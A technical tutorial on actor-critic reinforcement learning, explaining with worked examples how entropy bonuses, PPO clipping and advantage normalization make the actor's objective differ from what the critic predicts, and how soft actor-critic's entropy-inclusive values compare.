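# How entropy bonuses, PPO clipping and advantage normalization change the actor's objective

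## What do the actor and the critic each learn from?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train an actor and a critic together. The actor, also called the policy and written π, chooses actions. The critic predicts how much reward will follow, and training uses those predictions to identify which of the actor's choices turned out better than usual.

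In the textbook version, the critic predicts the same quantity that the actor is trained to increase. Working implementations change only the actor's objective. They add an entropy bonus that rewards randomness, clipping that limits how far one batch of data can push the policy, and normalization that rescales the advantages used to tell good actions from bad ones. Even a perfectly accurate critic can therefore leave out part of what shaped the policy.

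### The basic quantities

A robot is at a junction in a corridor. Its situation is the *state*, $s$. It can turn left or right, and each turn is an *action*, $a$. Turning left earns a *reward*, $r$, of 1 and ends the episode. Turning right earns 0 and leads to a room where the only action earns 2 and ends the episode.

The *discounted return* is the sum of rewards from step $t$ on, with later rewards counting for less:

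$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a left turn at the junction has return 1 and a right turn has return 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. These returns include only task reward, without any entropy bonus or penalty.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. The *value function* is the expected return from a state under that policy,

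$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s],$$

which at the junction is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.2. The *action value* fixes the first action as well,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a],$$

so it is 1 for left and 1.8 for right. The *advantage* is the difference between the two,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or −0.2 for left and +0.6 for right. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, advantages always average to zero within a state.

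*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

The robot's entropy at the junction is about 0.56. It would be 0.69 if the robot turned each way equally often, and 0 if it always turned the same way. The formula for entropy does not include reward, so adding entropy to an actor's loss brings in something that a prediction of return does not contain.

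When the actor is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is often a single score for the finished response.

### Why the plain actor and critic agree

Write θ for the policy's parameters, and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return from the start of an episode. A change in θ alters which actions the agent takes and also which states it meets afterwards, and the second effect looks awkward to measure. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient contains no derivative of the state distribution at all:

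$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad d^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

This is the policy gradient theorem. The proof starts from $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) Q^\pi(s,a)$. The product rule then gives one term with $\nabla\pi$ and one with $\nabla Q$. Rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so $\nabla Q$ is γ times the expected $\nabla V$ at the next state. Repeatedly substituting the formula for $\nabla V$ into itself leaves a sum of the $\nabla\pi$ terms over every state the policy visits, with weight $\gamma^t$ for a visit at step $t$.

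Action probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting any function of the state from $Q$ changes nothing on average. Subtracting $V$ puts the advantage into the formula, and the version that code can estimate from samples is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

We can check the theorem by hand at the junction. Let the probability of turning right be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $J = 1 + 0.8p$, and its slope with respect to θ is $0.8\,p(1-p)$, or 0.15 at $p = 0.25$. The theorem gives the same total, with right turns contributing 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.1125 and left turns 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.2) = 0.0375.

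The critic, with parameters $w$, learns by regression. Its loss is the squared error

$$L_V(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_w(s_t) - \hat G_t)^2\big],$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the critic target, the number that training fits the critic to for that state. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the targets. If the targets are observed returns, that mean is $V^\pi(s)$ by definition. At the junction the targets are 1 three quarters of the time and 1.8 otherwise, and the best single prediction is 1.2. That 1.2 is also $J$ for this robot, and the 0.15 above is its slope. The actor climbs the same expected return that the critic estimates.

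If the advantage is the complete observed return minus the critic's prediction, an inaccurate critic adds noise to the actor's gradient but no bias, because the prediction depends only on the state and averages out. Most implementations also *bootstrap*, using the critic's estimate of a later state in place of rewards not yet observed, and then the critic's errors do bias the actor. Sutton and colleagues showed that the gradient stays exact with a learned action-value critic if the critic has converged and its form matches the policy's in a particular way, but a neural network critic is not generally guaranteed to meet these conditions. A better critic would remove this estimation error, but not the gaps caused by terms left out of the critic's training.

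### Four algorithms

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) presents A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains the actor and critic on the same multi-step returns and adds an entropy term only to the actor's gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces PPO (proximal policy optimization), which reuses each batch of data for several updates and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected it. Soft actor-critic makes entropy part of the reward, so its critic predicts entropy too. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with PPO, where entropy is only an auxiliary bonus. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO for language models, drops the learned critic and scores each response against others in its group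 (*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, 2025).

PPO is the most useful of these to follow in detail, because all three of the actor-side changes meet in it. Its full loss, in the form that code minimizes, is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t \tilde A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\tilde A_t)\big] + c_v\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_w(s_t) - \hat G_t)^2\big] - c\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))\big].$$

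The first term trains the policy. Its probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of the sampled action divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and ε sets how far the ratio can move before clipping takes effect. The second term is the critic's squared error, weighted by $c_v$. The third is the entropy bonus, weighted by the entropy coefficient $c$. Schulman and colleagues wrote the same expression with the signs reversed, to be maximized, and used the raw advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ instead of the normalized advantage $\tilde A_t$. Normalization was introduced in the code.

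### One batch, in order

Many later libraries are modeled on OpenAI's own PPO code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) goes through that code line by line, and the code's settings for Atari video games are a good example.

The code first runs eight copies of the game for 128 steps each, giving 1,024 steps, and stores the action, its probability, the reward and the critic's current estimate at every step. Before this data is stored, one wrapper replaces each reward with its sign (+1, 0 or −1), and another treats every lost life as the end of an episode. The actor and critic both learn from these altered rewards, so the value head predicts the discounted sum of these signs up to the next lost life, which can differ considerably from the game score.

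Next come the advantages. PPO implementations generally use generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up later surprises with shrinking weights, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, with λ = 0.95 in the Atari settings. Take four visits to the junction, three left turns and one right, and suppose the critic currently puts the junction at 1.0 and the room at 2. The left turns get advantage 1 − 1.0 = 0, and the right turn gets 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.0 = 0.8.

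The code then adds the old value estimates back to the raw advantages to get the critic's targets, which are 1, 1, 1 and 1.8 for the four visits. Their mean is 1.2, the correct value for this policy, so the regression moves the critic's estimate from 1.0 toward 1.2. Up to this point, the actor and the critic use the same information, in units of reward.

At the next step, the code divides the data into minibatches (of 256 steps, in the Atari case). Within each one, it subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the junction's 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 become roughly −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Only the actor's loss uses these normalized numbers. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fair-division paper that documents its PPO training in unusual detail, specifies that the policy term uses the normalized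 advantages while the critic targets use the original ones. In the junction example, normalization makes the actor's first step about 2.9 times as long without changing its direction. If every reward were ten times larger, the critic's targets would also be ten times larger, but the actor's normalized advantages would not change.

After that, the code makes four passes over the 1,024 steps, reshuffling each time, for 16 gradient steps in all. (The defaults for simulated robots are ten passes over 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps.) Advantages and critic targets stay fixed throughout. On the first gradient step, every probability ratio equals one, and the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order, as Schulman and colleagues note. From the second step on, clipping can drop a sample's gradient from the actor's objective once its ratio has moved past the limit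 in the direction its advantage favors, which is the second difference between the actor's signal and the critic's. With the Atari setting ε = 0.1, the right turn at the junction stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability has risen from 0.25 past 0.275, even though its advantage has not changed.

The official code also limits how far the critic moves per batch, which affects how fast the critic reaches its target but not the target itself. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the critic's gradient vanishes only when its estimate has already moved past the limit in the direction of the target.

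The entropy bonus is the third departure. The code includes it in the loss after computing the critic's targets, so those targets contain no entropy term. The official defaults set its coefficient $c$ to 0.01 for Atari and 0 for simulated robots. A default PPO run on a robotics task therefore has no entropy mismatch.

The critic also affects the actor through shared layers and gradient clipping. In the Atari networks, the policy and the value head share all layers except the last, so the critic's regression changes the features the policy uses to choose actions. The code also scales down the actor and critic's combined gradient whenever its norm exceeds 0.5, so a large critic error can shorten the actor's step. Neither mechanism changes what the actor's loss rewards, but both may affect results. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", an ICLR Blog Track post, reports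 that separate networks clearly did better in simple environments and gives competing objectives as the probable reason.

### Does the actor have an objective at all?

An actor's *effective objective* is the function, if one exists, whose gradient its average update follows. For the plain actor with exact advantages and the $\gamma^t$ weights in place, this is $J$. Adding the gradient of another function to the update makes the effective objective the sum of $J$ and that function. Other modifications have no such simple interpretation, and an effective objective may not exist for them.

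If an update with components $F_1$ and $F_2$ is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ must equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$, because both are the same second derivative of that function. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) applies this test to the update that most implementations use, which omits the $\gamma^t$ weight in the actor but keeps discounting in the critic. In the paper's example, which has two decision states with one parameter each, the first cross-derivative is γ times the second. The two are equal only when γ = 1, so for any smaller γ the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

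With γ = 0.99, the mismatch in that example is one percent. Nota and Thomas also built a case in which exact updates drive the policy to the worst possible behavior, but it sets γ to 0, which few people would choose. Their result shows that we can't assume the update leads to a good policy, but it is weaker evidence about what usually goes wrong. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) still described what this update optimizes as an open problem.

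TD(0), the simplest bootstrapping rule for critics, is not in general the gradient of any function. Under standard conditions, it still converges to a predictable answer with linear function approximation and data from the policy being evaluated. So the critic lacks a strict objective in some of the same circumstances as the actor.

Within one batch, PPO's policy term is a well-defined function of θ that the optimizer is set up to increase. The function changes with the next batch, because the old policy, the advantages and the normalizing constants all change. This is why it is called a surrogate objective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that it does not optimize the true objective directly. Knowing what each surrogate rewards does not settle whether a long series of them amounts to optimizing any single function.

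### Three questions that sound alike

"What is this policy optimizing?" can mean at least three things. The first is what the update rule favors, which depends on the loss and its gradients. The second is what the trained policy does, which also depends on where training started, how long it ran and what the network can represent. The third is what the critic predicts, which for PPO and A3C is task return under the current policy, regardless of how that policy came about.

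The critic's value for the junction doesn't depend on why the policy falls short of the best return. Suppose that after more training the robot turns right nine times in ten, and the critic is accurate. It assigns the junction a value of 1.72, while always turning right would earn 1.8. The value would be 1.72 whether training had stopped too early or a large entropy bonus would keep the robot turning left one time in ten however long training continued.

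## What does an entropy bonus add that the critic does not count?

An entropy coefficient of about 0.36 would keep the robot at the junction turning left one time in ten, however long training continued. That number comes from a calculation in a single state. Suppose the actor maximizes its expected action value plus weighted entropy,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \tau H(\pi),$$

with the action values held fixed. The temperature τ is the weight on entropy in units of reward. If the actor's loss uses raw advantages, the temperature equals the entropy coefficient $c$. Normalizing the advantages breaks that equality.

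Give each action its own parameter $\theta_a$ and make $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. The derivative of the sum with respect to $\theta_a$ is then

$$\pi(a)\,\big[A(a) - \tau\,(\ln \pi(a) + H)\big].$$

The advantage raises the probability of actions that earn more than the policy's average. The entropy part raises the probability of any action for which $-\ln\pi(a)$ is greater than $H$, its average under the policy. In other words, it favors rare actions regardless of what they earn. The two parts cancel when $A(a) = \tau(\ln\pi(a) + H)$ for every action, and solving for π gives a *softmax* of the action values:

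$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

Turning right at the junction is worth 0.8 more than turning left, so the probability of turning right is $1/(1+e^{-0.8/\tau})$, which is 0.9 when τ is 0.36. With the Atari default of 0.01, the probability of turning left would be around $10^{-35}$. If a robot trained with that coefficient still turned left, the cause would have to be something else, such as too little training.

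The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the number of actions. Suppose a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens, one of which earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. At τ = 0.1, the softmax gives the good token a probability of only 0.18 because there are so many bad tokens. At τ = 0.05, it gives 0.9998. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that the usual entropy bonus can fail in language-model training because there are so many possible responses and so few good ones. It proposes computing entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the coefficient during training.

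### The term the bonus leaves out

At the junction, adding entropy as a bonus in the actor's loss has the same effect as including it in the reward, because the robot has no choices left after it turns. In longer problems the two can differ, because an action also affects which states come later, and some states allow more randomness than others.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, compared two gradient estimators that treat this effect differently. Write $H_t$ for the policy's entropy in state $s_t$. The estimator that they called naive, which A3C uses, is

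$$g_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - V(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla H_t\Big].$$

The one they called proper puts entropy into the return as well:

$$g_{\text{proper}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k (r_{t+k} + \tau H_{t+k}) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla H_t\Big].$$

Here $V_{\text{soft}}$ is the soft value, the expected sum of task reward and temperature-weighted entropy. Both estimators contain $\tau\nabla H_t$, which makes the policy more random in the states that the agent visits. The predictions $V$ and $V_{\text{soft}}$ average out, and so does $H_t$ inside the proper return, since it does not depend on which action the agent drew at step $t$. Subtracting one estimator from the other leaves

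$$g_{\text{proper}} - g_{\text{naive}} = \tau\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k H_{t+k}.$$

The naive estimator omits the current action's effect on the entropy of later states, so training doesn't make an action more likely for leading to a state where the policy will be random.

We can derive the proper estimator in the same way as the policy gradient theorem. Let $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ be the expected task reward after taking $a$ in $s$ plus all the weighted entropy from the next state on. The soft value of a state is then

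$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \tau H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)).$$

With no discounting and episodes that end, the same steps now leave a $\nabla H$ term beside the $\nabla\pi$ terms for each state:

$$\nabla J_{\text{soft}} = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\Big[\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \tau\nabla H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\Big].$$

Replacing $Q_{\text{soft}}$ with the ordinary $Q$ turns this into the naive update. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020) give a similar derivation in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* and point out that the actor's loss has the same form in both methods. The methods differ in whether the value calculation includes entropy. Including entropy there in PPO code means adding $\tau H_t$ to each reward before computing the advantages and critic targets, while keeping the existing entropy term in the actor's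 loss.

The total entropy that a policy collects is $\sum_s d^\pi(s)H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$. By the product rule, its gradient has two terms, because a change in θ affects both how random the policy is in each state and how often the agent gets there. The entropy bonus includes only the first term because it treats the visit frequencies $d^\pi(s)$ as constants.

For a language model, the missing term is the effect of an early token on the variety of possible continuations. One opening might lead to a stock phrase and another to dozens of reasonable sentences, but a bonus on each token's entropy doesn't reward the second opening for that. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) instead uses a sequence-level update that needs no critic. It weights the gradient of every token in a response by the response's reward times (1 + the log-probability of the whole response). The weight on an early token therefore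 depends on how improbable the rest of the response was. Responses with zero reward contribute nothing, so the update concerns variety only among rewarded responses.

### Two softmax policies

In the single-state calculation, the action values were fixed. In a longer problem, they depend on what the policy does later, so the softmax formula becomes an equation with the policy on both sides:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^\pi(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q^\pi(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

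This is the fixed point of the naive update, meaning a policy at which the average update is zero. It holds for a tabular policy, which has separate parameters for every state and action, as long as the agent visits every state. The link between these fixed points and action values comes from O’Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*. They wrote the policy as

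$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(A^\pi(s,a)/\tau - H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big),$$

which also works in reverse. Anyone who knows τ and the policy's probabilities can recover the ordinary advantages as $\tau(\ln\pi(a \mid s) + H)$, without consulting a critic. O’Donoghue and colleagues used this to extract action values from a policy and improve them with Q-learning, a method that can learn from old data. A neural network shares parameters between states and usually can't satisfy the equation everywhere, so the recovered advantages are then only approximate.

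With entropy inside the return, the best policy has the same form but uses soft action values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\tau\big).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) derives this policy from the soft Bellman equation, which relates each soft value to those of the states that follow. The paper contrasts this approach with the method of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which greedily maximizes entropy at the current step without favoring actions that lead to states where entropy will be high later.

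The two policies are the same when every action leads to the same amount of later entropy, because adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. This includes one-step problems, where there is no later entropy. Otherwise, a smaller τ brings both policies closer to choosing the action with the highest return, and usually closer to each other.

### Is the naive update the gradient of anything?

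Without discounting, the proper update is the gradient of return plus total entropy. We need the cross-derivative test again for the naive update, because Nota and Thomas limit their theorem to updates without entropy terms.

Consider a start state where the policy enters a room with probability $p(\theta_1)$ and otherwise ends the episode. The room has two actions, whose probabilities depend on $\theta_2$. Without discounting, the return part of the update is a true gradient and passes the test, so any failure must come from the entropy part, whose components are

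$$F_1 = \tau\,\frac{dH_{\text{start}}}{d\theta_1}, \qquad F_2 = \tau\,p(\theta_1)\,\frac{dH_{\text{room}}}{d\theta_2}.$$

The factor $p$ appears because the agent gathers data in the room only when it goes there. The first component does not depend on $\theta_2$, so its cross-derivative is zero. The second component's cross-derivative is $\tau\,p'(\theta_1)\,dH_{\text{room}}/d\theta_2$, which is zero only if the policy in the room is uniform. Because the cross-derivatives differ otherwise, the naive update is not the gradient of any smooth function, even though nothing is discounted. Adding the missing term, $\tau\,p'(\theta_1)H_{\text{room}}$, to $F_1$ makes the two cross-derivatives equal.

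Between updates, though, the actor does have a definite objective. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, wrote A3C's as

$$\sum_s d^{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(A^{\text{old}}(s,a) - \tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)\big),$$

where the visit frequencies and advantages come from the old policy. The policy that maximizes this is a softmax of the old advantages. Once the policy moves, however, both the frequencies and the advantages change, and the actor faces a different function. Neu and colleagues warned that gradient steps might therefore never settle, and said that they believed A3C did not converge, but they did not prove it. They also noted that O'Donoghue and colleagues had not shown that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that training reaches it.

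In a finite, discounted problem, at least one policy equals the softmax of its own action values. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the map from a policy to that softmax is continuous. There can be more than one such policy. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 where a softmax over ordinary action values has two fixed points for a range of temperatures. The paper studies SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values directly, but the equation is the same as the one above. At a temperature of about 0.06, SARSA's estimates bounced between the two fixed points and never became stable.

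Two solutions are possible because an action's ordinary value depends on how well the policy acts afterwards, and how well a softmax policy acts depends on the gaps between the values. If the agent can return to the same state, a policy that often picks the worse action can keep the two actions' values close together, so it continues to pick the worse action often. A policy that rarely picks the worse action can also sustain itself, by keeping the gap wide. Asadi and Littman showed that a different average, the logarithm of the mean of the exponentials, always gives a single fixed point. Including entropy in the return combines action values in this way, up to a constant, and Haarnoja and colleagues likewise find a unique solution for their soft values.

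When states never repeat, the naive equation also has only one solution. The values at the last decision depend only on the rewards, so they determine the policy there. That policy determines the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. A language model writing text never repeats a state if we treat each distinct piece of text as a state, since the text only gets longer. With exact tabular updates, training should settle in the same order, from the last decision back to the first. We can therefore work out where the naive update leads in such problems, even though it has no single objective.

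With an entropy bonus that the critic does not count, the actor is like a team in which a different person makes the decision in each state. Each person is paid for the whole team's return, plus a personal bonus for being unpredictable, but no one's pay includes anyone else's bonus. The team can settle into a stable pattern without maximizing any single total. If entropy were part of the return, everyone would be paid for the sum of all the bonuses.

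### An example with two paths

In an example with no discounting and τ = 0.1, the agent starts with a choice of two actions. One gives a reward of 1.0 and leads to a state with only one possible action. The other gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a state with eight equally good actions. In both states, the next action gives no reward and ends the episode.

An actor trained only on return learns to choose the first action every time. For an actor with an entropy bonus, the ordinary action values are 1.0 and 0.9. Their difference equals τ, so the first action is $e$ times as likely as the second and has a probability of 0.73. An accurate critic assigns the start a value of 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.97.

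When the return includes entropy, the eight actions on the second path raise its value. A uniform choice among eight has entropy ln 8, or 2.08, which adds 0.21 to the return at this temperature. The second action therefore has a soft value of 1.11, compared with 1.0 for the first, and the probability of the first action falls to 0.25. The soft value of the start is 1.14, while the expected task return is 0.93.

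| Actor's training signal | Probability of first action | Task return | τ × entropy at the start | τ × expected later entropy | Critic's value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Return and entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.973 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Entropy inside the return | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.057 | 0.155 | 1.137 |

At the start, the actor with the bonus gives up 0.027 of return for entropy worth 0.058. The bonus also makes its later choice among the eight actions uniform, which adds entropy, but this later entropy does not affect which path the actor takes.

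The effect of the eight actions depends on how we measure randomness. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel wrote their estimators with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform over $n$ available actions, the penalty is $\tau(\ln n - H)$. They describe this as an entropy bonus up to a constant, which is correct when every state has the same number of actions. In our example, a uniform choice among eight actions and a forced choice of one both have zero penalty, so the second path loses its extra 0.21. The first action then has a probability of 0.73 whether or not the return includes the penalty. Even with a fixed number of actions, the constant can matter if episodes vary in length, because an entropy reward accumulates over more steps in a longer episode.

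A policy can also have high entropy over actions without producing varied outcomes. If the eight actions all had identical effects, the entropy reward would still be 0.21. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example where two actions lead to the same state, so choosing uniformly among actions sends the agent there too often and makes the next state less varied. Redundant actions affect the ordinary bonus too, but only in the state where they are available. If the start had two identical actions with a reward of 0.9 instead of one, the bonus would lower the probability of the other action from 0.73 to 0.58.

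### What the critic does register

The critic trained alongside the entropy bonus gives a value of 0.973, which already reflects the 0.027 lost by sometimes taking the worse action but leaves out the 0.058 that the actor's objective adds for randomness at the start. In the state with eight equal actions, randomness does not reduce the reward, so the critic's value is zero whether the policy chooses uniformly or always picks the same action. The state with only one action also has a value of zero. A critic that counts entropy gives a value of 0.21 to the state with eight actions and 0 to the state with one.

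The lost return also affects earlier decisions, because the actor's advantages include it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1.0 and ends the episode, while the other gives no reward but leads to a room with two actions, whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The best possible return is 1.0 either way, so training on return alone favors neither path. With an entropy bonus and τ = 0.1, the policy in the room takes the better action with probability 0.73, which makes the expected return from entering 0.973. The actor therefore learns to enter the room slightly less than half the time, with probability 0.43. If the return includes entropy, the room's soft value is 1.03 and the probability of entering rises to 0.58.

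So an entropy bonus can steer the agent away from choices that an entropy reward would steer it toward. The bonus makes the policy random in the room, and the critic's value estimate at the start reflects the reward lost to that randomness but not the entropy gained. In a room like this, where every action ends the episode, the ordinary value is an average over the actions, so it can't exceed the best available reward. The soft value under the best soft policy is at least that reward, because always taking the best action would already earn that much.

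## What does a critic's estimate mean when entropy is part of the reward?

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the best-known algorithm that trains its critic on soft values. They designed soft actor-critic (SAC) for continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. With discounting, the objective is

$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[r_t + \tau H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big].$$

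SAC stores past steps in a large replay buffer and samples from it at random. Each entry holds a state, an action, the task reward and the next state, but no entropy. SAC computes the entropy with the current policy each time it draws an entry, so it can learn the current policy's soft values from data that older policies collected.

### How SAC trains the critic and the actor

The critic learns soft action values through the soft Bellman backup, a rule that builds the value of one step from the value of the next:

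$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a') - \tau\ln\pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

Averaged over the policy's own actions, $-\ln\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the entropy. One freshly sampled action $a'$ is therefore enough for an estimate, and the critic target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a') - \tau\ln\pi(a' \mid s')\big).$$

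In practice, SAC trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in this formula, because training an actor to maximize a critic's estimate tends to favor actions the critic overestimates. The target uses estimates from slowly updated copies of the critics, which makes training more stable.

Poupart (2025), in *Maximum Entropy RL*, explains that the soft action value $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ leaves out the current step's entropy because it takes the first action as given, so the policy does not choose it. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* calls the convention "a little bit arbitrary". Including the current entropy would add the same amount to every action's value in a state and leave their ranking unchanged. But the convention does affect how to interpret the critic's output. At the junction with τ = 0.36, the robot turns right nine times in ten, and the average of its soft action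 values is 1.72. The soft value of the junction is 1.84, because it includes another 0.12 of weighted entropy from the current choice. No policy can earn a return above 1.8 there, so a correct soft value can exceed the best possible return.

The actor moves toward a softmax of the critic's values. SAC measures the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, and picks

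$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\min_{\pi'}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\ \Big\|\ \frac{e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,\cdot)/\tau}}{Z(s)}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a projection, meaning the closest match within the kind of policy that the network can represent. For continuous actions, SAC uses a Gaussian passed through a squashing function that keeps each action between −1 and 1, and such a policy usually can't match the softmax exactly. Multiplying the divergence by τ and expanding it gives

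$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[\tau\ln\pi'(a \mid s) - Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)\big] + \tau\ln Z(s).$$

The last term does not depend on the new policy, so SAC drops it and never has to compute $Z$. The remaining terms form the actor's loss, which is the formula for $V_{\text{soft}}$ with the sign reversed. *OffCon³* (Ball and Roberts, 2021) writes the actor's objective directly as the soft value averaged over states in the buffer.

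SAC computes the actor's gradient by writing the action as a function of the state and random noise, then differentiating through the critic. This actor uses neither sampled advantages nor probability ratios, so advantage normalization and PPO clipping don't apply.

### Why the actor and critic agree again

Suppose the new policy minimizes the actor's loss in every state. The old policy was one of the candidates, so the new one must do at least as well when we score both with the old critic:

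$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \tau\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\big] \ge V_{\text{old}}(s).$$

The right-hand side appears inside the backup for the previous step. Replacing it with the larger left-hand side, and repeating this for each later step, shows that the new policy's soft action value is at least as high as the old one's for every state and action. Haarnoja and colleagues used this argument to prove that alternating between the two updates converges to the best soft value when the calculations are exact and the set of actions is finite. Their guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

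SAC's actor, unlike A3C's, gets credit for entropy in later states through $Q_{\text{soft}}$. The $\tau\ln\pi$ term in its loss accounts for entropy in the current state. As in training without entropy, the actor increases what the critic predicts, but that prediction now includes later entropy as well as task return.

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that SAC's training curves show the sum of rewards, which differs from the objective that SAC optimizes. They also evaluated the policy deterministically, using the mean of its action distribution. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this generally got more reward than sampling actions did. The critic's estimate describes the random policy and includes its entropy, so it doesn't predict how much reward the deterministic version will get.

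### How much of the value is entropy?

Expectations add, so the soft value splits into two sums:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}}_{\text{task return}} + \tau\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k H_{t+k}}_{\text{discounted entropy}}.$$

An agent that always chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 per step. With τ = 0.2, the entropy bonus adds 0.139 to the reward at each step. Over an endless sequence of steps with γ = 0.99, this adds 0.139/0.01, or about 13.9, to the value of every state. If the agent also earns a task reward of 0.1 per step, its discounted task return is 10, so entropy makes up more than half of the critic's estimate.

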